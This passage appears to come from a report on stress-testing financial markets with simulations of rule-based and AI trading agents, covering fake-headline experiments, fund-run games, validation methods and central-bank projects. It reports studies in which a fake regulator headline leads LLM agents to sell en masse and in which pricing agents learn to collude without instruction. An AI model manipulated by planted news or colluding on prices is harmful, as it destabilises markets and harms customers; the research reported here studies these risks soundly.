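Two studies from 2026 ran large numbers of simulations with AI agents in mind, but the researchers chose the shocks themselves.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, rated 15 published designs for LLM trading agents, based on the papers that describe them, and audited the released code of seven. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven releases enforced a loss limit outside the model. The study assessed designs and code, not behaviour in a market. Wang and Saxena ran only one design, TradingAgents, and only to measure how long a decision takes, which was more than four minutes.

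In their market experiment, Wang and Saxena asked three language models what to do with 300 shares under various conditions. When shown a fake headline about a regulator's investigation, two models always sold and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always all 300 shares. Wang and Saxena then simulated up to 800 simple agents that traded as often as these models had, each deciding once every four minutes.

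With agents based on one of the models, DeepSeek, the fake headline caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. Even without an attacker, a large program sale that lowered the price by 2.6% on its own led to a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs with 300 of these agents.

The simulation also reproduced the ten managers' problem. When agents automatically sold after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. When agents instead had to stop trading after a 3% loss, they added little or nothing to falls started by other people's selling.

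An agent can pass a test based on a past event because it remembers the event. In 2013 hackers posted a false report about President Obama on the Associated Press's Twitter account. Google's Gemini model sold in 28% of cases when shown the original text, and in 96% when Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President". When it didn't sell, it usually mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax.

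*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) presents a "stress harness" for the reserves behind a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to keep a fixed price. The harness simulates traders, liquidity providers and attackers. The researchers expect LLM-driven attackers to discover strategies that nobody specified, but their 1,200 runs could not show this because they used 12 scripted agents and preset shocks. In the most severe scenario, the token's maximum deviation from its target price averaged 3.2%, compared with 7.4% under an earlier design.

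You et al. used LLMs only in a small proof of concept, which produced three scenarios: a 15% fall in the price of the cryptocurrency ether, an audit revealing a $2 billion shortfall, and an attack that drained a trading pool. These are variations on familiar crises. The team left a formal comparison with real crisis data to future work.

One obstacle to a true search with LLM agents is the number of model calls it would need. In one check by Wang and Saxena, a live model made the decisions for the ten minutes after the headline, which took 10,003 calls for 15 runs. At that rate, the 2,000 simulations that Lee and colleagues used for one starting position would take about 1.3 million calls. A tester could search with simulated agents and then replay the worst cases with live models. The simulated agents did well in the check. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 live agents, and in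 the same number with simulated ones.

### When the simulator causes the failure

An adversary earns its reward for any failure in the simulator, including one that could not happen in reality. A good search is likely to exploit any simulator error that makes failure easier. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Pilots rarely do this, and the simulator left out early warnings that would make it even rarer. In another case, the researchers could not tell whether aircraft could ever get into the starting position.

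In the standard version of Wang and Saxena's market, all agents decide every four minutes, and the fake headline crashes the market in every run with 400 agents. When each agent instead had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the orders spread out and only 13% of runs crashed. With 600 agents, 97% still crashed. Because of its convenient assumption about timing, a search in the standard version would have found a real mechanism but underestimated how many agents make crashes likely.

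Testers can rerun each failure the search finds under different assumptions and keep only the failures that recur, although this cannot correct an error shared by every version of the simulator. A failure that disappears can still help testers learn what protects the system, which here is variation in decision times.

### Finding more than one kind of failure

Lee and colleagues' reward treats all failures alike, so after the adversary finds one, it uses the remaining runs to search for more probable versions of it. The researchers got variety by starting from 100 different positions and sorting the results by hand. In one group, aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, and in another, pilots at first did the opposite of what they were told. Variety was harder to get in the comparison with the older system, where the 28 near-collisions came from only 10 of the 2,700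 starting positions.

One remedy is to reward the search for trying something new. Corso and colleagues describe several measures of coverage, such as the size of the largest region that contains no tested case. Testers can also use such a measure to decide when to stop, for instance when further runs barely change it.

*Quality-diversity search* keeps the best example of each kind of failure. For the ten managers, a tester could sort failures by the number of days with bad news. The program stores the most probable failure for each number, makes small changes to the stored cases and runs the changed versions. It replaces a stored case whenever it finds a more probable one of the same kind. Ordinary adaptive stress testing would return only the week of 2% falls, but this search would also return the single 10% fall and the two 5% falls.

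The extra cases matter when someone designs a remedy. A rule that halts trading when the price drops 8% in a day would interrupt the single 10% fall but not the week of 2% falls, because during that week the price never drops more than 6 points in one day, even with the managers' selling. A supervisor who had seen only the single large fall might have thought the halt was enough. However, the tester has to choose how to sort the failures, and a rare kind can stay hidden behind a more common one if nobody thought to separate them.

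In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues found no near-collision and could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The 3/*n* bound for random tests does not apply to these searches, because an adversary's choices are not a random sample of real conditions. Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate, but only if the artificial shocks include every kind that causes failures. If a 10% rise could set off a cascade as easily as a 10% fall, shocks centred on the fall would almost never include a rise, and the estimated rate would be about half the true one.

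## Agent-based simulations with rule-based and AI traders

To search for failures in a market, a tester needs a simulator, usually an agent-based model. Each trader, bank or fund in the model is a separate program with its own holdings and way of making decisions. The tester chooses the starting positions and any outside shock, then lets the agents trade. Their orders determine prices, so the tester doesn't have to specify in advance how a crash unfolds.

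In older agent-based simulations, the agents follow fixed rules. In some newer ones, they learn by trial and error or run on a large language model, so the tester does not write the rules for how they respond.

### One round of trading

A simulated market usually runs in rounds, each standing for a period such as a minute or a day. Every round goes through the same steps:

1. Each agent receives the latest price and any news.
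2. Each agent decides whether to buy, sell or wait, and sends its orders.
3. The simulation matches buy orders with sell orders.
4. The price of the last trade becomes the new market price.
5. Each agent's cash and holdings change according to its trades, and the next round begins.

Models of flash crashes typically match orders through an *order book*, a list of outstanding offers to buy or sell. A *limit order* sets the worst price its sender will accept and can wait in the book. A *market order* trades immediately with the best offers available.

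Suppose a share last traded at 100 and three buy orders are waiting. A market maker has offered to buy 100 shares at 99 and another 100 at 98, and will hold no more than 200 shares in all. A long-term investor has offered to buy 300 at 95. Fund A has to sell 150 shares. Managers B and C hold 200 shares each. B sells all its shares once the price is 98 or lower, and C sells all its shares once the price is 95 or lower.

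| Round | Seller | Buyers | Last price | Buy orders left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fund A, 150 shares | Market maker, 100 at 99 and 50 at 98 | 98 | 50 at 98, 300 at 95 |
| 2 | Manager B, 200 shares | Market maker, 50 at 98; investor, 150 at 95 | 95 | 150 at 95 |
| 3 | Manager C, 200 shares | Investor, 150 at 95 | 95 | None |

The tester chose only Fund A's sale, which lowers the price by 2% on its own. After three rounds the price is down 5%, Manager C still has 50 shares to sell, and nobody is offering to buy them.

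Adding a bargain hunter who offers to buy 200 shares at 98 when the price falls that far makes the outcome depend on which order arrives first. In round 2, the bargain hunter and Manager B react to the same price. If the bargain hunter's order arrives first, B sells everything at 98 and C never sells. If B's order arrives first, the price drops to 95, C sells to the bargain hunter at 98 in the next round, and the market has a small flash crash. Simulations often shuffle the order in which agents act, so a tester has to run them many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

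### What central banks have found with rule-based agents

*Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, surveys research from 24 central banks and seven other public institutions. Central banks first used agent-based models to study payment systems, and since the 2007–09 crisis most of the work has been about financial stability. The survey defines agent-based models broadly enough to include most network models and system-wide stress tests, such as Farmer and colleagues' model of Europe.

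Several of the models simulate flash crashes. In 2015 Bookstaber and colleagues at the US Office of Financial Research found that differences in how often traders make decisions can reduce the supply of buyers and sellers and make extreme price movements more likely. In the example above, a bargain hunter who checked the price only every third round would arrive too late to help Manager B. Trading pauses give slower traders time to catch up. In a 2018 Bank of England model, Kårvik and colleagues found that flash episodes became more common as high-frequency traders got faster, and that halts triggered by large price movements made the episodes rarer and smaller.

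Another model by Bookstaber and colleagues, from 2018, covers hedge funds, their prime brokers (the banks that lend to them) and the cash providers that fund those banks. It examines forced sales that start with either a fall in asset prices or a cut in funding. A fund may have to sell even if prices haven't fallen, because a cash provider lends less to its broker, which then lends less to the fund. A scenario made up only of price falls would miss these sales.

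The models can also show a remedy's side effects. Borsos and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Kerbl of a simulated market where traders buy with borrowed money. A ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) made prices calmer on ordinary days but increased the risk of extreme movements. A tax on transactions made crashes rarer but day-to-day prices more volatile. Only a compulsory limit on risk both reduced volatility and made trading easier, and the three measures affected one another when combined. A tester who judged each measure by a single scenario could easily have recommended the wrong one.

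Harmless rules can also combine badly, which a small simulation of May 2010 illustrates. The mutual fund company's program tried to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute. Suppose that other trading amounts to 30,000 contracts a minute, and that fast traders pass on the program's contracts so that each changes hands *k* times within the minute. If *S* is what the program sells in one minute, then in the next it sells

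0.09 × (30,000 + *kS*).

| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Program's sales in the fifth minute | Minutes needed to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,000 | 26 |
| 6 | about 5,600 | 14 |
| 12 | about 15,800 | 7 |

When *k* is below about 11, the program settles at a steady pace. Above that, its own sales raise its target by more than the amount sold, so it sells faster every minute until it has nothing left. Neither the program nor the fast traders have a rule for accelerating. The figures are illustrative, but they show that a tester who knows both sets of rules can find a tipping point without knowing what will happen on any particular day.

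Rule-based agents can switch strategies. In a 2021 model by Levelt and colleagues, banks repeatedly chose between keeping their leverage constant and maximising their expected benefit, and booms and busts were milder than when every bank kept its leverage constant. This partly answers the Lucas critique, though the modeller still has to specify the strategies the banks choose from.

### A fund with thirty AI investors

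*Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published by the European Central Bank, is the most detailed study of AI agents in a financial run. It replaces the investors in a textbook model with programs and simulates a mutual fund with 50 investors. Twenty never take their money out. The other 30 choose once between *redeeming* (taking their money out now) and staying.

An investor who redeems gets 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry, and those who stay bear the cost. The strength of the fund's investments is θ, a number between 0 and 1. If *W* others redeem, an investor who stays gets

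2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*).

When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others redeem, and 0.79 if all 29 others redeem. The best choice depends on what the others do, and both "everybody stays" and "everybody redeems" are stable outcomes. Redeeming is better whatever the others do when θ is below 0.5, and staying is better even if all the others redeem when θ is 0.77 or above.

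Anand and colleagues ran the game with 25 values of θ from 0.4 to 1 and varied three other conditions:

- *Default risk.* The fund's investments either pay the full return, with probability θ, or nothing. The average payoff is the same as before.
- *Private information.* Each investor receives an estimate of θ that may be off by up to 0.01, or in other runs by up to 0.05, and does not know the true value.
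- *Illiquidity.* The extra assets that the fund has to sell for each redemption range from 5% to 35%.

Economic theory makes a clear prediction for each of the first two. Default risk should not matter to investors who care only about their average payoff. With private estimates, a single threshold should replace the two stable outcomes, as in Danielsson and Uthemann's model of runs. With the standard figures, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.57.

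Anand and colleagues played the game with two kinds of AI investor. *Q-learning* is a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each Q-learning investor keeps a table with an estimated value of redeeming and of staying for each of 75 ranges of θ. After each game, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff.

Each investor usually chooses the action with the higher estimate but sometimes chooses at random, less often as training continues. Anand and colleagues trained groups of 30 such investors in 25 runs of 500,000 games each.

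The LLM investors had no training in the game. Each was a separate call to DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, with a prompt that explained the payoffs and asked for a decision. Anand and colleagues repeated the experiment three times. Because the model writes out its reasoning, they could also use a second language model to classify what each investor expected the others to do.

The table compares the results when investors know θ.

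| θ | Theory | Q-learners, no default risk | Q-learners, default risk | LLM investors, with or without default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.60 | All or none redeem | None redeem | All or nearly all redeem | Some redeem |
| 0.80 | None redeem | None redeem | All or nearly all redeem | None redeem |

Without default risk, the Q-learners switch together from redeeming to staying when θ reaches about 0.56. This is the best threshold for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. With default risk, they keep redeeming until θ is about 0.85, far above the level at which staying is better whatever the others do.

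### Why the Q-learners ran from a sound fund

Anand and colleagues attribute the excessive redemptions to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. If θ is 0.8 and everybody stays, an investor receives 2 in 80% of games and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.6. Each default cuts the estimated value of staying by a tenth. Starting from 1.6, five defaults in a row would reduce it to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming.

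The chance of five defaults in a row is only one in 3,125, but the investors play hundreds of thousands of games. Once the estimate falls below 1, the investor redeems and rarely learns that staying has become worthwhile again. Redeeming also lowers the payoff for those who stay, so one investor's bad luck makes the others more likely to leave.

It takes more defaults to make a slower learner redeem. If each new payoff counted for 1% of the estimate instead of 10%, it would take 47 defaults in a row to bring the estimate from 1.6 to below 1. In the experiments, the faster investors learned, the sooner they drifted back to redeeming, while the slowest stayed invested throughout the simulation. Anand and colleagues think slow learning only postpones the problem.

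Reducing the losses from default made the investors more willing to stay. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, and the good outcome paid correspondingly less, the θ at which they switched to staying fell by about 0.2. Letting the fund run out of cash had the opposite effect. With all investors active and latecomers receiving nothing, this threshold rose from about 0.85 to about 0.95. Redeeming had also become risky, but each run reduced the payoff from staying by more.

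One objection is that the failure depends on a crude algorithm. If the investors kept making some choices at random at a constant rate, they would keep discovering that staying pays, and their estimates would be more accurate. Anand and colleagues accept this but consider it unrealistic because experimenting with real money is expensive. A firm might still train its program with a better method or test it against known payoffs before using it. The result is good evidence that this kind of learner can create a run in a healthy fund, but weak evidence about how often commercial trading programs would do so.

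This failure fits the definition of an interaction failure more closely than a simple programming error would. A single Q-learning investor playing without default risk correctly switches from redeeming to staying at about 0.5. Under default risk, the fault begins in each investor's own learning, and the other investors' redemptions then make it worse. To separate the two causes, a tester could train one investor with default risk while all the others always stay.

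### Identical language models that disagree

The LLM investors made almost exactly the same choices with and without default risk. In their written reasoning, they compared average payoffs and correctly worked out how many other investors would have to leave before staying no longer paid off (20 at θ = 0.6, for example).

But they disagreed about what the others would do. At θ = 0.55, some reasoned that everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for the group, and stayed. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or prepared for the worst. All had received the same prompt, and the researchers had set the model to give its most likely answer. Anand and colleagues think tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to switch the model from one line of reasoning to another.

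At θ = 0.6, the simulated fund loses some of its investors, and which ones leave is unrelated to their circumstances. A conventional test could hardly include a response rule that produces this result. Its organiser might assume that no investors redeem or that all do, and either assumption would agree with economic theory.

Private information made the LLM investors more predictable. In one round, θ was 0.55 and each investor's estimate of it was off by up to 0.05. Every investor reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold and calculated that threshold. Fourteen stayed and 16 redeemed, but this time the split came from their different estimates. Across all values of θ, the share that redeemed stayed close to the theoretical prediction. The Q-learners matched the theory when the estimates were precise and redeemed too much when they were noisy.

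Inefficient redemptions by LLM investors rose with illiquidity, much as theory predicts. Illiquidity made little difference to Q-learners with default risk and precise estimates, because they already redeemed at almost every value of θ.

The model may have performed well with private estimates partly because of its training. Some of the investors explicitly recognised the problem as a "global game", as economists call it. Anand and colleagues argue from the earlier disagreement that the model was not simply repeating a solution from its training data. That is reasonable for the version with known θ, but less convincing for the version in which all the investors reached the textbook answer. The researchers expect more disagreement if a prompt described the situation in ordinary language without explaining how the private estimates work, but they did not test this.

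The LLM investors also decided only once, all at the same time, without seeing anyone else leave. In a real run, an early withdrawal can prompt the next one. Anand and colleagues suggest letting language models learn over repeated games as a next step, which might bring back some of the Q-learners' problems.

### Sellers that learn not to compete

Simulated markets outside finance have produced a different failure, in which sellers collude without being told to. Anand and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simple market with a few sellers. The programs reliably learned to keep profits above the competitive level without communicating. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents based on language models could also learn to collude.

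In a simple example, two shops sell the same product, which costs them 4 per unit, and 100 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper. If both charge 8, each sells 50 units and earns 200 per round. A shop that cuts its price to 7 sells to everyone and earns 300 in that round. If the other shop then cuts its price to 5 and the first follows, each earns only 50 per round from then on. A program that remembers past prices can learn from such episodes to keep its price at 8.

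Each program does what its owner asked, and a test of one shop against a competitor with fixed prices would find nothing wrong, but customers are harmed. In the fund game, the same learning method led to the opposite kind of failure, because the Q-learners settled on an outcome that was bad for themselves.

### Traders that follow a written instruction

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market where language models trade with one another through an order book, so it has a market price, unlike the fund game. Each agent receives plain-English instructions to act as a particular type of trader, such as a value investor, who buys shares that look cheap, or a momentum trader, who buys when prices have been rising.

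For example, one agent is described in its instructions as a speculator. It divides the expected dividend of $1.40 by the 5% interest rate to value the share at $28. The price is $29, so it offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. It returns the order in a fixed format that the simulation can process, along with its reasons.

The simulation then matches the orders as follows:

1. It adds new limit orders to the book, unless they can trade immediately.
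2. It matches market orders to buy with market orders to sell at the current price.
3. It fills any remaining market orders from the book, and turns what is left over into limit orders at prices likely to attract a trade.

Before each trade, the simulation checks that the buyer has the cash and the seller has the shares. Trading takes place in rounds because language models respond too slowly for continuous trading, and the simulation randomises the order in which agents' decisions arrive.

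Lopez-Lira found that the agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and concluded that they do not try to maximise profit unless told to. Prices moved towards the share's underlying value, but also formed bubbles and reacted slowly to news, depending on the mix of traders.

This obedience gives a stress tester a good idea of how an agent will trade, much as a selling threshold does for the ten portfolio managers. But it also means an agent can go on selling into a falling market, whereas a human momentum trader who keeps losing money will probably stop at some point. The tester would need to find out whether anything outside the language model stops the agent.

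Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on similar models could react in the same way and make markets less stable. In *Ex Machina*, 30 copies of the same model disagreed, but only where the problem had several defensible answers. When θ was very low or very high, they all did the same thing. In Wang and Saxena's experiment with a fake headline about an investigation, two of the three models always sold, so herding may follow clear bad news but not ambiguous bad news.

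### Agents that look at the same signals

Two trading programs may fail together even if their predictions usually differ. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) distinguishes the predictions that programs make from the features they use to describe the market. Each simulated agent turns market data into a list of features, forecasts the next price change as a weighted sum of those features, and trades on the forecast.

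Suppose two trading agents detect only the recent price trend and the balance of buy and sell orders. The first relies entirely on the trend and the second on the orders. On a calm day, the trend is +1 and the balance is −1, so one agent buys while the other sells. In a crash, both features are −3 and both agents sell. A third agent that compared prices with company profits might have bought, but no such agent exists if every firm builds its agent on the same underlying model. A supervisor who compared the two agents' forecasts on calm days would have concluded that the market was diverse.

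In Qiu and Han's trading rule, low volatility also encourages agents to take larger positions. Without trading costs, each agent's position would equal its forecast divided by the product of price variance and its risk aversion. When volatility doubles, variance quadruples, so an agent with the same forecast wants to hold only a quarter as much. If agents with similar features all build up large positions during a calm period, they will try to reduce them at the same time when volatility rises.

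Qiu and Han propose testing whether shared features matter in their own right by comparing two groups of agents whose forecasts differ by about the same amount on average. One group uses similar features and the other diverse ones. Both trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. Qiu and Han hypothesize that the groups will behave alike until the shocks arrive, when the group with similar features will sell together more often. They also expect the danger to rise sharply once features become similar enough, well before the agents are identical.

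These remain hypotheses, because the draft describes the experiments but reports no results. Its policy section still calls the sharp rise in danger a "finding". The agents are also simple forecasting formulas, not language models, so even a positive result would not show whether commercial AI systems share blind spots in this way. The proposal is useful for designing tests, however, because it gives supervisors a reason to compare agents in extreme simulated conditions instead of relying on their ordinary trading records.

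### Project Logos

In April 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to test the risks of AI, with a focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The committee had criticised the Bank for taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied.

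*Project Logos* is a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, launched in June 2026. It will place LLM agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The main question is what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The researchers will study how the agents interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to limits over time.

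The comparison with rule-based managers should help to separate the effects of using language models from those of the simulated market. If both kinds of manager sold together after the same shock, the cause could be a shared limit on losses. If only the LLM managers did, the tester would have reason to examine their common model or instructions. The poster for the BIS's *Project Logos* also lists plans to examine how the agents amplify stress and to test interventions. The project will produce a proof of concept and a report, but in August 2026 the BIS listed it as ongoing and had published no results on its project page.

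The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reported that the Bank of England was considering introducing safeguards such as "kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. By November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

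### How much the tester still writes in

A simulation with AI agents removes some of the tester's guesses about responses, but the tester still chooses the game. Anand and colleagues chose one that economists had designed to produce runs, so the possibility of a run was built in. Q-learners also ran from a fund strong enough to be safe, and identical language models split into two camps, though neither result was written into the simulation. A fixed response rule would rule out surprises like these. The simulation still cannot show failures that depend on something missing from the game, such as a lender that stops funding the mutual fund.

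Simulated markets also have sharper boundaries than real ones. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "permeable" for an economy of AI agents that is closely connected to the human economy. They expect such an economy to emerge without anyone planning it, with risks for the wider financial system. The simulated mutual fund is sealed off, so its investors have nowhere else to put their money and its sales do not lower the value of other funds. A tester can add these links, but for each one must again decide how the outside world responds.

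Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Anand and colleagues rewrote their prompt in neutral terms, with "Action A" and "Action B" in place of redeeming and staying. The payoffs did not change, but fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming. They suspect that mentioning money made the model more cautious, an effect that other work links to training with human feedback. A third version described the scenario in ordinary language and gave much the same results as the original. A tester who tried only one wording would not know whether an outcome came from the market or from the phrasing.

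The number of agents matters even when each behaves identically. Using the formula for the fund game, with 50 investors in total, one can work out the range in which a run is possible although the fund is sound:

| Investors who can redeem | Values of θ at which everyone may run from a sound fund |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 10 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| 35 | 0.50 to 1 |

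With 35 active investors, even the strongest fund in the game could suffer a run. A simulation with ten agents would make the danger look minor, and its results would not show how quickly the range of vulnerable funds widens as investors are added. Wang and Saxena's simulated market was just as sensitive to the number of agents.

Anand and colleagues used only one language model, so their results may not hold for another developer's model or a later version of the same one. The experiment is fairly easy to repeat. With 25 values of θ, 30 investors and three repetitions, one version of the game takes 2,250 model calls, so a supervisor could rerun it whenever a widely used model changed. Anand and colleagues recommend that supervisors first collect data on the types of AI that firms use, since a stress test that treats all AI investors alike would miss the differences they found.

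Their experiments also tested the two kinds of investor separately. At θ = 0.6, an investor should redeem if it expects more than 20 others to do so. Suppose that 22 of the 30 active investors are Q-learners that have learned to redeem under default risk, and the other eight are LLM investors that know this. All eight should then redeem too, although many of them would have stayed in a fund with only LLM investors. Testing each type separately would not show this, and neither would a mixed test in the wrong proportions. With 15 Q-learners, for example, an LLM investor would still do better by staying if fewer than five of the other LLM investors redeemed.

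## Validating simulations of failures that have never happened

No real mutual fund has collapsed because AI agents rushed to withdraw their money, so Anand and colleagues had no event to compare with their simulated runs. Anyone who simulates an unprecedented failure has this problem, whereas weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day. Unless the failure happens, the tester needs indirect evidence that the simulation behaves like the real system in the respects that matter.

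### Why a match does not prove a model right

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always change the outcome, and different models can produce the same result. A correct prediction therefore confirms a model only in part. If a model predicts that a price will fall by 25% and it does, concluding that the model is right commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because another model may predict the same fall.

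In one model of the ten portfolio managers, all the thresholds are 5%. In another, they rise from 5% to 23% in steps of two percentage points.

| Event | Final fall, identical thresholds | Final fall, thresholds two points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4% shock | 4% | 4% |
| 5% shock | 25% | 25% |
| 5% shock, and a buyer lifts the price by 1 point after the first round of sales | 24% | 6% |

Both models fit perfectly if the only evidence is one quiet day and one crash, as in the top two rows, but they predict different results for a remedy. With identical thresholds, all ten managers have sold before the buyer arrives. With spaced thresholds, only one has sold by then, and the buyer keeps the price from reaching the next manager's threshold. The size of the fall doesn't show which model is right, but a record of each sale would.

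Oreskes et al. concluded that models are mainly valuable as heuristics, meaning that they help people think about a problem. The warning is sensible, but no model of a market could meet a standard of complete proof. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) uses a more practical standard from Sargent called *operational validity*. A simulation meets it if its output is accurate enough for its purpose across the situations in which people intend to use it. Stress testers have trouble showing this because they intend to use the simulation in situations for which nobody has data.

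### Matching the regularities of markets

Price changes in most markets share statistical regularities, known as *stylized facts*. Extreme changes are far more common than a bell curve predicts, turbulent periods cluster, and one price change is almost no help in predicting the direction of the next. Modellers often check whether their simulated prices show the same patterns.

Very different models pass this check. Borsos and colleagues report that order-book simulations from several institutions, with traders' rules written by the modellers, reproduce the extreme changes and the clustering. *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) reproduced all three regularities without any written rules for traders. Its model, built at J.P. Morgan, learned from billions of trading events in more than 9,000 American shares to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next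 word. A simple program carries out each predicted order and feeds the new price back to the model.

In Bookstaber and colleagues' 2015 order-book simulation, extreme price movements become more likely because traders make decisions at different speeds. TradeFM does not assume different decision speeds, yet it also produces extreme movements. A regulator therefore cannot determine whether slowing down the fastest traders would prevent crashes just by checking that a simulation matches the stylized facts.

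The check is more useful for rejecting models than for confirming them. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, describes a long dispute over whether models can be validated or only invalidated. Either way, a tester can discard a simulator whose price changes follow a bell curve, because it will produce far too few large falls.

A model can also pass validation because most of the data come from ordinary trading. TradeFM sorts trade sizes into a small number of ranges, which the researchers set using data from February 2024 alone. Every trade above the 99th percentile goes into one range, so the model cannot distinguish a large order from an enormous one. The researchers did this to avoid wasting capacity on very rare events, which is reasonable for simulating a normal day. They also mention stress testing as a possible use, but a stress test depends on the difference between large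 and enormous orders.

### Replaying the past and predicting new data

A tester can start a simulation from the positions in a real episode and see whether it produces the same outcome. This is a harder test than matching regularities because it includes a crash. But a modeller can adjust a complicated simulation until it reproduces almost any single episode. To guard against this, the modeller can fix every setting using one event, such as the crash of May 2010, and then run the simulation on another, such as the jump in bond prices in October 2014.

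The replay should include days when nothing went wrong, such as the days of the two earlier futures sales at least as large as the one on 6 May 2010. If the simulated market crashes in all three cases, the simulation doesn't show what was special about 6 May.

Validation should check the path a simulation takes as well as its outcome. Lee and Seering (2026) warn in *SLALOM* that a simulation can reach the right result in the wrong way. Their method sets "gates" at several points in time, each spanning two standard deviations either side of the average in real cases. A simulation that misses a gate fails, even if it ends in the right place. For each variable, the method also measures how far the simulated path lies from the real one.

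Lee and Seering built their gates from recorded meetings of 15 four-person design teams, using measures such as how far one speaker dominated. They then scored three invented paths, with lower scores being better. The path that moved through the same phases as the real teams scored 0.049, the one that stagnated scored 0.096, and the one in which a single speaker took over scored 0.480. The method can separate cases that were deliberately made different, but it has not yet been shown to catch unplanned errors in a simulation.

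The method also stretches or compresses time to find the best alignment between two paths. This suits conversations, because a simulated discussion may take fewer turns than a human one. In a market, it could hide the most important difference, since a sale that may be harmless over five hours could do damage in 20 minutes. Anyone using the method on flash crashes would have to check speed separately. Lee and Seering also say that without detailed data over time, the choice of gates becomes arbitrary, and for an unprecedented failure there is no real path.

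Another test is whether a model can predict data that the modeller did not use to build it. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues trained TradeFM on 2024 data and kept January to September 2025 for testing. They also tried it on Japanese and Chinese shares, where its predictions were moderately worse. Economic agent-based models have passed similar tests. According to Borsos and colleagues, Hommes and Poledna built a model of the euro area and tested its forecasts around the 2007–08 financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the Covid recession. Its forecasts for periods outside the fitted data were generally much better than those of standard economic models.

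Those results are stronger evidence than a match with ordinary days because the test periods include crises. But predicting unseen data is weak evidence when those data resemble the data used to fit the model. If no shock in twenty years has been large enough to make the ten managers sell, a model in which they never sell, fitted to the first ten years, will correctly predict every day of the next ten but miss the crash that follows the first 5% shock.

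### Checking the parts and comparing models

Testers can check parts of a simulated market separately, such as the order-matching program, the traders' rules and the effect of a sale on the price. Good data exist for some parts. Borsos and colleagues mention a 2020 model by Liu and colleagues at the US Office of Financial Research, which contains thousands of banks with decision rules observed in practice. More often, modellers have assumed rules that seemed sensible to them, according to a 2007 paper by Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta that Larooij and Törnberg cite.

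Small errors in modeling one part can greatly change the outcome once the parts interact. Suppose a tester knows the exact thresholds of the ten managers, spaced 3 points apart from 5% to 32%, and measures on calm days that each sale lowers the price by 2 points. In the simulation, a 5% shock ends in a 7% fall. If each sale in a falling market actually lowers the price by 3 points, the first sale takes the fall to 8%, which triggers the second manager, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is down 35%. At 2.9 points per sale, only the first manager would sell and the fall would stop at 7.9%.

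The tester modeled every manager's rule correctly but still missed the crash by relying on a single measurement of a sale's effect. The tester should instead run the simulation with a range of values, from 1 to 4 points per sale. If the result changes abruptly anywhere in that range, the tester should report it, because nobody can measure the effect of a sale in a crash precisely enough to rule out that change.

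Comparing independent models can reveal errors that checking the parts misses. A tester could simulate the same large sale in a rule-based market model and in one that learned from data, like TradeFM. If the price collapses in both, the collapse is unlikely to come from a programming mistake in either. Larooij and Törnberg report that researchers who tried to reproduce older agent-based models almost always failed, and that some published findings turned out to result from software bugs.

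Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Two simulated markets in which nobody buys after prices fall will both crash, even if their code is very different. The tester should therefore list the assumptions the models share and change them, for example by adding buyers to both.

### Language models that stand in for people

A simulated trader that runs on an LLM has to behave like a human investor if it stands in for one. If the tester wants to know how AI traders behave, as in Project Logos, the LLM is itself the subject of the study and doesn't have to resemble people.

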